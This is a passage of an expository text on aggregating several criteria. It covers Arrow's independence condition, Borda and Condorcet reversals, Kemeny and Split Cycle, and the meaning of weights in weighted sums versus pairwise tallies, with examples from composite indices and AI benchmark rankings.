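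Independence is hard to combine with other reasonable conditions, as an example with three criteria shows. Suppose a method treats all criteria alike and all options alike. Under independence, it can then compare two options only by how many criteria favour each, so every pair splits either 3 to 0 or 2 to 1. If the rankings are abc, bca and cab, then a leads b, b leads c and c leads a, each by 2 to 1. Whether a 2-to-1 lead puts an option ahead or behind, the result is a cycle, so a 2-to-1 lead has to count as a tie. Now let the rankings be abc, acb and bac. Since a leads b and b leads c by 2 to 1, a ties with b and b ties with c. The method must therefore tie a with c, even though all three criteria rank a above c.

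Arrow's theorem is stronger because it requires only that no single criterion be a dictator, so giving the criteria different weights does not avoid the impossibility. An analyst can rule out cycles by giving one criterion more than half the total weight, but the majority ranking is then the same as that criterion's ranking.

Choosing only a winner, rather than a full ranking, does not avoid the problem either. *Global Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, State-Salient Decision Rules and the Strict Condorcet* (Lahiri, 2023) treats the criteria as possible states of the future. If a rule meets a version of independence for winners and never chooses an option that another beats in every state, it must always choose the best option in one particular state and ignore the other states. On profiles that have a Condorcet winner, choosing that winner meets the independence condition, but Lahiri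 shows that this fails once an option can win by tying some of its contests.

### Reversals under the Borda count

Fishburn constructed an example with seven rankings of four options, in which removing the option in last place turns the Borda ranking upside down.

| Number of rankings | With d | Without d |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | c, b, a, d | c, b, a |
| 2 | b, a, d, c | b, a, c |
| 2 | a, d, c, b | a, c, b |
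| Borda points | a 13, b 12, c 11, d 6 | c 8, b 7, a 6 |

Including d moves a from last place to first, even though all seven rankings place a above d and nobody would choose d while a is available. Each option gains one point for every ranking that places it above d, which is 7 points for a, 5 for b and 3 for c. In general, adding an option n changes the gap between a and b by T(a, n) − T(b, n), where T is the pairwise tally. If a was ahead, b overtakes it when T(b, n) exceeds T(a, n) by more than a's lead.

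Minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze and Kemeny all rank c, b, a here, whether d is absent or in last place.

The running example can show how far this effect goes. Let W again be the total weight of criteria 1 to 3, which rank the projects A, B, C, while criteria 4 and 5 rank them B, C, A. Now add projects that come last on criteria 1 to 3 and between C and A on criteria 4 and 5. Each of them is worse than both B and C on every criterion. With m projects in all, the Borda totals are

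A: W(m − 1)

B: W(m − 2) + (1 − W)(m − 1)

so A wins only if W is above (m − 1)/m. That is 2/3 for three projects, the upper end of the band found earlier, then 3/4 for four and 9/10 for ten. A remains the Condorcet winner throughout whenever W is above 1/2.

With the differential weights used earlier, W is 0.7 and A narrowly wins the three-project Borda count. Adding one project puts B ahead, 2.3 to 2.1. A supporter of B who cannot influence the weights or assessments could therefore change the outcome by proposing a project with no chance of winning, as long as the list is still open.

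### Scores on a moving scale

A weighted sum of measured scores has the same weakness if the normalisation depends on which options are in the table. Suppose an analyst applies min-max normalisation to two criteria with weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Total without S | Total with S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Q | 60 | 8 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| R | 0 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
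| S | 0 | 20 | – | 0.40 |

Without S, the second criterion runs from 2 to 8, so Q's six-point lead over P is worth the full weight of 0.4. Adding S extends the range to 2–20, and the same lead is worth only 0.13. Q then falls behind P, although S comes third.

The analyst can prevent this by fixing the two ends of each scale in advance. An option's total then depends only on its own scores, so a new option cannot change the order of the others. With scales of 0 to 100 and 0 to 20, P beats Q by 0.64 to 0.52 whether or not S is present. Fixed scales are not necessarily the right ones, though. If the second scale ran from 0 to 10, P and Q would tie at 0.68.

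A Condorcet method chooses P with or without S, because criterion 1 has more than half the weight. But this stability comes from ignoring criterion 2 altogether.

### Condorcet winners and cycles

A Condorcet winner is still the Condorcet winner after other options are removed, because it beats all those that remain. Adding an option can change this only if the new option beats or ties it.

A combined ranking is less stable when the majority preferences contain a cycle. In Condorcet's example with 60 rankings, minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze and Kemeny all give the order b, c, a. Without c, a beats b by 33 to 27, so including c changes the winner from a to b.

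Kemeny's method offers some protection, because removing the top or bottom option from a Kemeny ranking leaves the rest in an optimal order. Young calls this property local stability. If the remaining options had an order with more support, using it in the full ranking would have given that ranking more support too. In Condorcet's example, removing a leaves b, c, and removing b leaves c, a. Only removing c, the middle option, reverses the other two. Local stability is useful to a committee that screens out hopeless applications. The Borda count lacks it, as Fishburn's example shows.

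Arrow and Raynaud argued that an analyst usually examines a small part of a very large set of possible options, so the decision should not change because someone remembers another poor option. Their 1986 book proposes a procedure that finds the largest entry in each option's row of the pairwise tally and ranks last the option whose largest entry is smallest. The procedure then deletes that option and repeats with the rest.

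Condorcet's 60 rankings show that removing an option can reverse the order of two others under this procedure, although some of the literature on country indices credits it with full independence. The best pairwise result is 33 for a, 42 for b and 35 for c, so a goes last. Since b beats c by 42 to 18, the order is b, c, a. Without c, the procedure puts a above b. Arrow's theorem already implied some such failure, since the procedure accepts every profile, always returns an order, respects unanimity and has no dictator. The procedure does guarantee that dropping options from the bottom of its ranking leaves the rest in place, because it builds the ranking from the bottom and uses only the options still in the table.

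### Evidence from AI benchmarks

Rankings of AI models face this problem constantly because new models keep arriving. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) studied results from HELM, a framework that tests language models and records several measurements for each. It used the results for 22 models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and treated each measurement as a voter.

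On formal logic, GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, followed by Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Qwen1.5 was the fastest, followed by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 gave the shortest answers, followed by GPT-4 and Qwen1.5. The majorities therefore form a cycle, with GPT-4 above Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 above GPT-4. The researchers found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

They then tested the Borda count on the 15 most accurate models in each subject, using accuracy, running time and answer length. Adding one more model reversed the order of at least one pair in 44 of the 57 subjects. In world history, the added model was Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. Adding it moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5.

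These two counts measure how easily a cycle or a flip can occur somewhere in a large table. A subject counted as cyclic if any of 20 sets of three measurements produced a cycle among any three models. The 15 models form 105 pairs that could flip. For a given choice of models and measurements, cycles were much rarer. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of 198,702 cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings of the same sizes.

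That average depends heavily on which measurements the analyst combines. Four of the six measurements in this test were versions of accuracy that differed only in how closely the model's answer had to match the correct one.

| Three measurements | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100% |
| Two accuracy, one efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
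| One accuracy, two efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

The last row is closest to a real decision with several criteria, because near-copies of one measurement hardly count as separate points of view.

Single-peakedness and group separability are patterns in rankings that prevent cycles when the number of equally weighted criteria is odd. A profile is single-peaked if the options can be placed on one line, like parties from left to right, so that each criterion ranks the options on either side of its top choice lower the further away they are. When Gordienko and colleagues compared three models on the subject of human aging, accuracy ranked them B, A, C, speed ranked them C, A, B, and brevity ranked them A, C, B. All three rankings fit the line B, A, C, and A beats each of the others by 2 to 1, even though each criterion has a different top choice.

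In a group-separable profile, any set of three or more options can be split into two groups so that every criterion ranks one whole group above the other, though criteria may disagree about which group is higher. A third condition, that no two criteria disagree about more than one pair of options, also rules out cycles, but it requires near-unanimity. The first two conditions still hold when a ranking is repeated to give it more weight.

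As long as the majorities form a consistent ranking, adding a model does not change the order of the others, because the order of each pair depends only on that pair's entries in the tally.

A majority ranking can be consistent without meeting any of the three conditions. Gordienko and colleagues ranked standard machine-learning algorithms by accuracy, training time and prediction time on 80 datasets from OpenML, a collection of machine-learning tasks. Only 4 datasets met one of the conditions, but 40 had a consistent majority ranking and 61 had a Condorcet winner. An analyst can therefore skip the conditions and check the tally for cycles directly. The conditions are more useful in advance, for judging whether new options are likely to create cycles.

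The Borda count also satisfies Arrow's independence on some restricted sets of rankings, but they are almost the opposite kind. *Arrow's single peaked domains, richness, and domains for plurality and the Borda* (2024) describes these sets as "hierarchically cyclic". The simplest contains only abc, bca and cab, the three rankings that make majority voting cycle. In these rankings, a is always either one place above b or two places below it, so the Borda count puts a above b exactly when rankings with more than two-thirds of the weight do.

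### Maskin's defence of the Borda count

A reversal is a fault only if the third option is irrelevant to the choice between the other two, and Maskin argues that it often isn't. Suppose that 45% of voters rank x, z, y and 55% rank y, x, z. With 3, 2 and 1 points for first, second and third place, x gets 245 points per 100 voters, y gets 210 and z gets 145. If the first group moves z to the bottom, y gets 255 and x still gets 245, so y wins, although nobody has changed their order of x and y. In Maskin's view this is reasonable, because the first group's preference for x over y was probably stronger when they ranked z between the two.

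The argument assumes an observer who has no information that distinguishes the options. In a simple case, a voter gives x, y and z a high, a middle and a low value, and each option is equally likely to have any of the three. If z lies between x and y, the gap between x and y is the distance from high to low. Otherwise it is the smaller distance between two neighbouring values. On average, then, an option ranked between two others is evidence of a stronger preference between them, even though the voter only submitted a ranking.

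Maskin's modified condition therefore lets the number of options between x and y matter, but nothing else about the other options. This still excludes plurality voting. In the election example, no voter ranked Rubio between Kasich and Trump, so moving Rubio from first place to last should not have mattered. Maskin's proof that only the Borda count satisfies the modified condition also uses six milder conditions. The method must accept every profile, treat voters alike, treat options alike, respond to increased support, have no sudden jumps, and keep the same winner when groups with identical overall rankings combine.

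Maskin assumed a continuum of voters, but a table with five criteria corresponds to only five voters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extended the result to a finite number of voters by adding a condition that a small change in the rankings should not have too large an effect. For three options, Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructed rules that meet the modified condition and other sensible requirements but are far from the Borda count, so some of Maskin's extra conditions are essential. For four or more options and finitely many voters, Gendler (2024), in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, showed that the only rules that meet the modified condition, accept every profile, and treat voters alike and options alike are the Borda count, its exact reverse,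 and a permanent tie.

These theorems cover equal weights. A Borda count that weights voters unequally meets all of Maskin's conditions except equal treatment of voters, but Maskin does not know which other methods would qualify without that condition.

The modified condition also gives little protection against added options. It allows everything that happened in Fishburn's example, because d lies between a and b, and between a and c, in two of the rankings. It also allows the reversal in the running example, because the added projects lie between B and A on criteria 4 and 5. Maskin's observer would read each added project as evidence that B is far ahead of A on those criteria, but someone who knew that a supporter of B had proposed the projects to cause the reversal would not. The inference is more reliable when the list of options is set independently, as with all the universities in a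 country, than when interested parties can add to it.

A different way of weakening Arrow's condition leads to a Condorcet method. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) combines five widely accepted conditions with one called coherent independence. Roughly, a third option may cancel one option's defeat of another only by forming a cycle with them. Only Split Cycle meets all six conditions. It discards the smallest majority in every cycle and keeps the other defeats. The two approaches thus disagree about whether a third option reveals how strong a preference is or how far the majorities conflict.

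Maskin does not recommend the Borda count for political elections. In *Condorcet Voting* (2025), Foley and Maskin argue that Condorcet voting is better than plurality, runoff and ranked-choice voting, partly because voters' feelings about a third candidate should not decide a contest between two serious ones.

### Merging groups of criteria

In the earlier example with two panels of referees, pooling the rankings overturned a result under a Condorcet method. A method is consistent, or satisfies reinforcement, if an option that comes first in each of two groups always stays first after pooling.

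Every scoring rule is consistent, since its totals add up across groups. Conversely, Young proved in 1975 that any consistent method of choosing winners that treats all criteria alike and all options alike must be a scoring rule, possibly with further scoring rules to break ties. With three or more options, no Condorcet method is a scoring rule, so none can be consistent.

Condorcet's 60 rankings again provide an example. Minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze and Kemeny all put b first. Suppose a second group has seven rankings b, a, c and five rankings a, b, c. Its Condorcet winner is also b, which beats a by 7 to 5 and c by 12 to 0. When the two groups are pooled into 72 rankings, a beats b by 38 to 34 and c by 37 to 35, so every Condorcet method must choose a. The Borda count chooses b in each group and in the pooled set.

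Young and Levenglick (1977) show in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle* that every Condorcet method can choose the same option from several groups of rankings but a different one when the groups are pooled. Suppose a profile of n rankings has no Condorcet winner, and the method chooses a although b beats a by a margin of k. Suppose also that in a second group, n + k rankings put a first and b second, n put b first and a second, and all of them agree on the rest. The method must choose a from this group, because a is the Condorcet winner, with a margin of k over b. When this group is pooled with two copies of the original profile, the copies give b a margin of 2k over a, so b leads a by k overall. Since b also beats every other option, the method must choose b from the whole, although it chose a from each of the three parts.

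How much this matters depends on the number of criteria, since each criterion acts as a voter. Brandt and colleagues found by computer search that, with three options, every Condorcet method is inconsistent once there are eight or more voters. With up to seven, some refinements of minimax avoid the problem. A buyer comparing three cars on five equally weighted criteria can therefore use a Condorcet method that is consistent. Unequal weights can quickly push the number of voters past seven. For example, one criterion with weight 0.4 and four with weight 0.15 are equivalent to 20 equal voters, eight of them with the same ranking.

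### When a favourable criterion does harm

When a criterion that ranks a above b is added to a single profile, the winner can also change from a to b, which is the no-show paradox described earlier. This cannot happen under a scoring rule, because the new ranking never gives b more points than a.

Moulin's theorem shows that no Condorcet method can give the same guarantee when there are four or more options. To illustrate, suppose 15 criteria rank four options. Three rank them a, d, c, b; three rank them a, d, b, c; five rank them d, b, c, a; and four rank them b, c, a, d. Four more criteria are then added, all ranking the options c, a, b, d.

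| Margin | 15 criteria | 19 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| b over c | 9 | 5 |
| d over b | 7 | 3 |
| d over c | 7 | 3 |
| a over d | 5 | 9 |
| c over a | 3 | 7 |
| b over a | 3 | −1 |

Minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze all choose a with the original 15 criteria and b when four more are added. All four new criteria rank a above b, which turns a's defeat by b into a narrow win. But they also raise the margin of a's defeat by c from 3 to 7 and reduce the margin of b's defeat by d from 7 to 3.

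Every other Condorcet method also runs into this paradox. Suppose a method chose d from the 15 criteria. If we add four criteria that rank d first and a second, d should still win, but a would now beat each rival by 1 and be the Condorcet winner. Similar additions rule out b and c, so a method that avoids the paradox has to choose a. Once the four criteria that rank the options c, a, b, d are added, it must choose either a or c, because those criteria rank b and d below a. If it chose a, adding six criteria that rank a first and c second would make c the Condorcet winner. If it chose c, adding four that rank c first and b second would make b the Condorcet winner.

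This argument involves at most 25 voters. According to Brandt and colleagues, later researchers found a proof that needs only 12 voters and showed that none works with fewer. So a decision with four options and fewer than 12 equally weighted criteria can avoid the paradox, although the familiar Condorcet methods were not designed to do so.

If an index is compiled with a Condorcet method, adding an indicator that rates country A above country B can lower A's position relative to B. That is hard to defend in public, and it is one of the better arguments for a scoring rule when the set of indicators changes from year to year.

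### Kemeny's partial escape

In the example with 60 and 12 rankings, Kemeny's method puts b first in each group but not when the groups are pooled. The first group's full Kemeny ranking is b, c, a and the second's is b, a, c. If the two full rankings had been the same, pooling would not have changed the result, because an order's support in the pooled profile is the sum of its support in the two groups. An order with the most support in both groups therefore has the most support overall. This also holds if one group counts for more than the other.

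Young and Levenglick proved that this kind of consistency, applied to whole rankings instead of winners, is compatible with Condorcet's principle. Kemeny's method is the only one that satisfies both, treats all options alike and respects unanimity. Their strong version of Condorcet's principle also forbids placing an option directly below one that it beats.

An agency might rank countries separately on health and income indicators, then combine all the indicators into one ranking. If the two separate rankings are identical, Kemeny's method will preserve that ranking, but with many countries they almost never will be. Only a scoring rule guarantees that a country in first place on both lists stays first in the combined ranking.

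## What does a weight mean in each method?

Suppose the agency ranking countries on health and income gives health twice the weight of income. In a weighted sum, this means two points for income make up for one lost point for health, while in a Condorcet method it means health gets twice as many votes as income. An agency that wants one of these meanings but uses the other method may get a ranking it did not intend.

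### Exchange rates

In a weighted sum, the ratio of two weights is an exchange rate between criteria. Losing one point on criterion 1 lowers the total by w₁, and gaining w₁/w₂ points on criterion 2 offsets the loss. With weights of 0.4 and 0.15, it takes 2.67 points on criterion 2 to offset one point on criterion 1. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, derive the exchange rate for any index by dividing the effect of a small change in one criterion by the effect of a small change in the other. For a weighted sum, this rate is always w₁/w₂, whatever the option's scores.

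A weight in a weighted sum is an exchange rate between points, so it depends on the scale used to mark each criterion. In the running example, A and B tie if the agency marks criteria 4 and 5 out of five instead of ten. To restore B's lead, the agency would have to give those two criteria weights of 2/7 each and the others 1/7 each, even though its view of the criteria had not changed.

Munda and Nardo use an example with three countries. Their GDPs are 32, 80 and 100 billion euros, and they protect 60, 70 and 40 per cent of species. If one percentage point of protected species is worth 100 million euros of GDP, and GDP is measured in millions of euros, the weight on species must be 100 times the weight on GDP. If each score is instead expressed as a percentage of the highest one, 100 million euros becomes 0.1 of a point and one percentage point of species becomes 1.43 points. The same trade-off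 then requires a weight on species only 0.07 times the weight on GDP.

Equal weights on normalised scores also fix an exchange rate, usually one that nobody chose. In this example, equal weights on percentages of the highest score make one percentage point of species worth 1.43 billion euros. After min-max normalisation, equal weights make it worth 2.27 billion, because the GDP range is 68 billion euros and the species range is 30 points. If a country with a GDP of 200 billion joined the list, the two figures would rise to 2.86 and 5.6 billion.

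According to Munda and Nardo, the only unambiguous way to set these weights is to ask about trade-offs directly. For example, an analyst describes a project that scores 5 on both criterion 1 and criterion 4, and a second one that is identical except for a 7 on criterion 1. The manager then says what score on criterion 4 would make the second project only as good as the first. If the answer is 4, two points on criterion 1 are worth one point on criterion 4, so w₄ = 2w₁. Four such answers, and the rule that the weights sum to 1, determine five weights.

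These questions are hard to answer and require scores known with certainty. Index builders usually ask easier ones. In the budget allocation process that the OECD describes, experts divide 100 points among the indicators by importance. In the analytic hierarchy process, they compare indicators in pairs and rate how much more important one is than the other on a scale from 1 to 9. The OECD warns that the resulting weights act as trade-offs and are "not importance coefficients". An expert who calls patents three times as important as internet use has probably not considered whether a one-point gain on patents should offset a three-point loss on internet use.

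### Blocks of votes

Bouyssou, in *Outranking Methods*, suggests reading a weight in a pairwise tally as a "number of votes", which does not depend on the unit or range of the scores. Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo, in *Weights and importance in linear aggregation*, compare three countries on five indicators, including solid waste, which has a weight of 1/3. Waste is 0.4 for country A, 0.7 for B and 0.35 for C, and lower is better. C leads A by 0.05 and B by 0.35, but gets the same 1/3 for waste in both comparisons.

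Weights that restore the original result in a weighted sum can change the result in a Condorcet method. After the change of scale, weights of 1/7 and 2/7 restored B's lead in the weighted sum. The change of scale does not affect any ranking, so A still wins under a Condorcet method with equal weights. If the agency used weights of 1/7 and 2/7 there, criteria 4 and 5 would hold 4/7 of the votes and B would beat A.

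Saltelli and colleagues conclude that weights in a pairwise tally are true measures of importance. This is right in that the weights do not depend on the criteria's units, but a criterion's influence is not proportional to its weight. If three criteria have weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, any two of them form a majority, so the third has as much influence as each of the others on which option wins a pairwise contest. Only methods that use the size of the majorities, such as Kemeny's, treat it differently. Bouyssou makes a similar point about the first version of ELECTRE, where the exact weights do not matter as long as the same groups of criteria are strong enough to win.

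In a Condorcet method, a criterion with more than half the weight decides every comparison between options that do not tie on it. Suppose that criterion 4 in the running example has a weight of 0.51 and each of the others has 0.1225. The Condorcet order is then B, C, A, the same as the order on criterion 4 alone. C beats A because it leads by one point on that criterion, although A leads C by 4, 2 and 6 points on the first three criteria and trails by one on the fifth. A weighted sum with the same weights puts A above C by 6.2 to 5.4. If A and C had tied on criterion 4, A would have won the Condorcet comparison on the other criteria. A criterion with exactly half the weight can never be outvoted, and the comparison is tied only when all the others oppose it.

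The rule also applies to groups of indicators. Three indicators with a weight of 0.2 each decide every comparison on which they agree, so an analyst who includes three versions of one measurement may unknowingly give that measurement control of the ranking.

### Places instead of points

A weighted Borda count compares two options by multiplying each criterion's weight by the number of places between them on that criterion. The weights are again exchange rates, but between places, so one place on a criterion with weight 0.4 offsets 2.67 places on a criterion with weight 0.15. Changing a criterion's unit has no effect because it does not change the order. A larger lead counts for more only if more options lie between the two.

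In a weighted sum, a criterion with a weight below 1 cannot decide every comparison, because the lead it gives an option can be arbitrarily small. Under the Borda count with m options, the smallest lead is one place and the largest is m − 1, so a criterion with a weight above (m − 1)/m decides every comparison in which it does not tie the options. This is the same threshold A needed earlier to beat B among m projects.

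| | Weighted sum of scores | Weighted Borda count | Condorcet method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weight multiplies | the lead in points | the lead in places | nothing; it all goes to the leader |
| New unit on one criterion | changes what the weight does | no effect | no effect |
| Added options | no effect if the scales are fixed | can change the lead | no effect on the pair's tally |
| Weight that decides every untied comparison | only 1 | above 2/3 for three options, 9/10 for ten | above 1/2 |

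### Compensation

Compensation means offsetting a poor result on one criterion with a large advantage on another. A weighted sum allows it without limit. In the running example, B's two large leads make up for A's three small ones. Munda and Nardo object that, in a sustainability index, economic growth could then make up for any amount of environmental destruction, and clean air could make up for a loss of drinking water.

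Under a Condorcet method, raising B's scores on criteria 4 and 5 would not help it against A, however high they went, because A's three wins would still carry more votes than its two defeats. Good results can therefore outweigh bad ones under a Condorcet method too, but this depends on how many votes they carry.

Munda and Nardo argue that anyone who uses weights to express importance has to use a Condorcet method. Whether protected species matter more than GDP does not depend on how anyone measures them. The weights in a Condorcet method don't depend on the measurements either, but those in a weighted sum do. Most published indices are therefore inconsistent, because they use weights that express importance in a weighted sum.

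Munda and Nardo are right about the inconsistency, but there are other ways to remove it. As they explain, an analyst can keep the weighted sum and ask for exchange rates between criteria instead of asking how important each one is. A weighted Borda count is also unaffected by units, so choosing a Condorcet method over it requires a further argument against compensation.

A more basic reply is that a criterion's importance may make little sense without a range of values. A buyer may say that price is the most important criterion for a car. If the three cars available cost within 50 euros of one another but differ greatly in safety, the buyer probably does not want price to decide. A Condorcet method with more than half the weight on price would still choose the cheapest car, unless an indifference threshold removed the small differences. Munda and Nardo accept that information about the intensity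 of preference may be lost. Figueira, Greco and colleagues defend the outranking approach in *Electre Methods* (2010), but concede that it is "better" to use another method when all the criteria are quantitative, unless the data are imprecise or the user wants to limit compensation.

The choice between the methods depends mainly on whether differences in scores are meaningful. If a point is worth roughly the same along the whole scale, and someone can say what it is worth on the other criteria, a Condorcet method loses useful information by ignoring the size of each lead. If the scores are grades or rough judgements, an exchange rate between them has little meaning, and it is easier to defend treating weights as votes.

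### One disastrous score

A Condorcet method does not guard against options with one terrible score, although the label "non-compensatory" suggests that it does. Suppose a bridge design scores 9 on cost, speed, appearance and capacity but 0 on safety, while a rival scores 8 on all five. With equal weights, the first design wins the pairwise contest by 0.8 to 0.2, and it would win by the same margin if its safety score were 7. The weighted sum ranks the rival first, by 40 to 36. But a weighted sum can also favor an unsafe design, since four 10s and a 0 would beat five 7s by 40 to 35. A geometric mean would reject the unsafe design in both cases, because a single zero makes the product zero.

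ELECTRE handles this with a veto, which stops x from outranking y if y leads by more than a set veto threshold on any criterion. If the veto threshold for safety is 5, the rival's lead of 8 prevents the unsafe design from outranking it, whatever the other scores are. With no indifference threshold, the rival has only 0.2 of the weight on its side, so it does not outrank the unsafe design either, and the two are incomparable. With an indifference threshold of one point, the rival counts as at least as good on every criterion, so it outranks the unsafe design.

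Figueira and colleagues give an example with four equally weighted criteria. The first option scores 9.5, 9.5, 8.1 and 5.4, and the second scores 8.3, 8.3, 7.3 and 8.5. The first wins the weighted sum by 8.125 to 8.100 and leads on three of the four criteria. In their version of ELECTRE, a lead of up to one point counts as indifference, and a lead of two points or more counts as a full preference. The concordance is then 0.75 for "the first is at least as good as the second" and 0.9 for the reverse. If the required level is 0.7, each outranks the other, so the result is indifference. With a veto threshold of 3 on each criterion, the second option's lead of 3.1 on the last criterion prevents the first from outranking it, so the second is preferred.

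A lead of 3.1 blocks an option while a lead of 2.9 would not, which may seem odd. ELECTRE III, a later version, makes the change more gradual. A discordance index d rises from 0 at the preference threshold to 1 at the veto threshold. If d exceeds the concordance c, the method multiplies c by (1 − d)/(1 − c). With a veto threshold of 4 in the same example, d is 0.55, so the result stays at 0.75. With a threshold of 3.2, d is 0.92 and the result falls to 0.25.

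To set a veto threshold, Bouyssou suggests imagining two options. The first is better on every criterion except one, where it has one of the worst scores and the second has one of the best. If the decision maker still judges the first option at least as good as the second, that criterion needs no veto. Otherwise, the analyst narrows the gap on that criterion until the decision maker agrees, then sets the threshold slightly above that gap.

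A criterion's veto is separate from its weight, so safety could have a weight of only 0.05 and still block any option. Unlike the weight, the veto threshold has a unit, so an analyst who changes the criterion's scale has to convert the threshold too. Whether a veto applies also depends on the rival. A design that scored 2 on safety would be vetoed in a comparison with one that scored 9, but not with one that scored 4. If a score of 2 is unacceptable in itself, it is simpler to set a minimum score and exclude the design before ranking the rest.

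### Stated weights and actual influence

Even if the builders of an index treat weights as importance, they can check afterwards how much each criterion influences the result. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, use a measure that the statistician Karl Pearson introduced in 1905, the correlation ratio:

Sᵢ = variance of the average index score at each value of criterion i / variance of the index

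Sᵢ is the share of the variance in index scores that would disappear, on average, if criterion i were held fixed. For example, countries with the same life expectancy differ less in their index scores than countries in general do. When the index rises in a straight line with the criterion, Sᵢ is the square of their correlation.

Their first example is a dean who rates staff by the simple average of publications, teaching and administration. If the three are uncorrelated, and publications have a variance of 7 while the others have a variance of 1, publications have an influence of 7/9 and the others 1/9 each. (The paper prints 1/63 for the latter, but the shares of uncorrelated criteria must add up to 1.) Standardising the scores removes this difference. But if teaching and administration then have a correlation of 0.7 with each other, each has an influence of 0.66, nearly three times the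 0.23 for publications, even though the weights are equal.

Paruolo and colleagues applied the measure to six published indices. For each index, they divided every criterion's weight by the largest weight, did the same with the influences, and recorded the largest gap between the two ratios.

| Index | Criterion, and the one it is compared with | Ratio of weights | Ratio of influences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
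| Human Development Index 2010 | life expectancy, income | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Index of African Governance | human development, rule of law | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Shanghai university ranking 2008 | performance per head, papers in *Nature* and *Science* | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Times Higher Education ranking 2008 | recruiters' opinions, academics' opinions | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Human Development Index 2009 | school enrolment, GDP per head | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
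| Sustainable Society Index | sustainable world, use of resources | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

In the Sustainable Society Index, the two criteria in the table have the same weight, but Paruolo and colleagues estimate their influences at 0.06 and 0.64. Some of the index's criteria are negatively correlated, so a country's gains on one tend to cancel its losses on another. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the correlations among the four criteria range from 0.70 to 0.81. Their influences are all between 0.78 and 0.84, although their weights range from 1/9 to 1/3, and Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic". For the Times Higher Education ranking, Saltelli and colleagues rescale the influences to add up to 100%. Recruiters' opinions have a weight of 10% and an influence of 24%, while the staff-to-student ratio, the ranking's measure of teaching, has a weight of 20%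 and an influence of 9%.

The gaps are estimates that depend on how the data are smoothed, and for the Sustainable Society Index the gap could be anywhere from 0.38 to 0.98. Unequal weights also produce some of the gap by themselves, because influence grows with the square of the weight. If two criteria have weights in the ratio 1 to 2, their influences are in the ratio 1 to 4, which gives a gap of 0.25 even when the criteria are standardised and uncorrelated. This does not explain the results for the Index of African Governance or the Sustainable Society Index, where the criteria in the table have equal weights.

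An index builder could try to choose weights that produce the intended influences. For the dean, weights of 0.46 for publications and 0.27 for each of the other two criteria would make all three equally influential. If the influences rise in a straight line, exactly one set of weights meets any given targets, but some of the weights may be negative. For example, if two standardised criteria have a correlation of 0.8, the second has 0.64 of the first's influence even when its weight is zero. To bring that down to a third, the builder would have to give the second a negative weight. Paruolo and colleagues tried this on five of the indices, leaving out the 2010 Human Development Index, which multiplies its criteria. Only the Sustainable Society Index could meet its targets without negative weights.

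An indicator can have a high influence on an index even when its weight is reasonable. School enrolment is correlated with the 2009 Human Development Index partly because richer countries send more children to school, and this would be true with any sensible exchange rate between enrolment and income. Measuring influence can therefore show that a weight doesn't reflect an indicator's importance, but not that the weight is wrong as an exchange rate.

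Paruolo and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, a Condorcet-like method, in which weights "would fully play their role as measure of importance". It would solve the dean's first problem, because variances have no effect on a pairwise tally, but not the second. If the three standardised scores follow a normal distribution, teaching and administration agree about 75% of pairs of staff, and on those pairs they outvote publications 2 to 1. The majority agrees with the ranking by teaching on about 87% of pairs and with the ranking by publications on about 63%.

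## When do equal and differential weights lead to different results?

When people cannot agree on weights, they often give every criterion the same one. In the running example, that choice can change the weighted-sum winner. B wins by 7.6 to 7.0 with equal weights, but A wins by 7.3 to 7.1 with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. A is the Condorcet winner with either set of weights.

### Equal weights and near-copies

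The result under equal weights depends on what someone has decided to count as one criterion. If the agency replaces one of the five criteria with two near-copies, such as two surveys with almost the same question, and weights all six equally, the effect is the same as keeping the original five and giving that criterion a weight of 1/3 and each of the others 1/6. When criterion 4 is split this way, three criteria favour A over B and three favour B over A, so A ties with B and is no longer the Condorcet winner. If the agency splits criterion 3 instead, A catches up with B on the Borda count, at 8 points each.

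*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) describes this problem in tests of AI models. GLUE, a benchmark for language models, averages results over several tasks, two of which, CoLA and SST-2, are known to be similar. Adding many more tasks like one already on the list would favour the models that are good at it. If someone adds n near-copies to a list of m equally weighted criteria, the copies have n/(m + n) of the total weight, which approaches 1 as n grows. In a Condorcet method, the copies determine the result once they have more than half the weight, like the three versions of one measurement in the previous section.

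The simplest remedy is to sort the criteria into groups of near-copies, give each group the same total weight, and divide that weight equally within the group. But similarity is a matter of degree, so any fixed cut-off would be arbitrary. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) avoids this by averaging the weights over many cut-offs. Suppose two criteria are 0.25 apart on a scale where 1 means unrelated, and a third is unrelated to both. For cut-offs below 0.25, all three criteria are separate and get 1/3 each. For cut-offs above 0.25, the close pair form a group and get 1/4 each, while the third gets 1/2. Averaging equally over all cut-offs from 0 to 1 gives weights of 0.27, 0.27 and 0.46.

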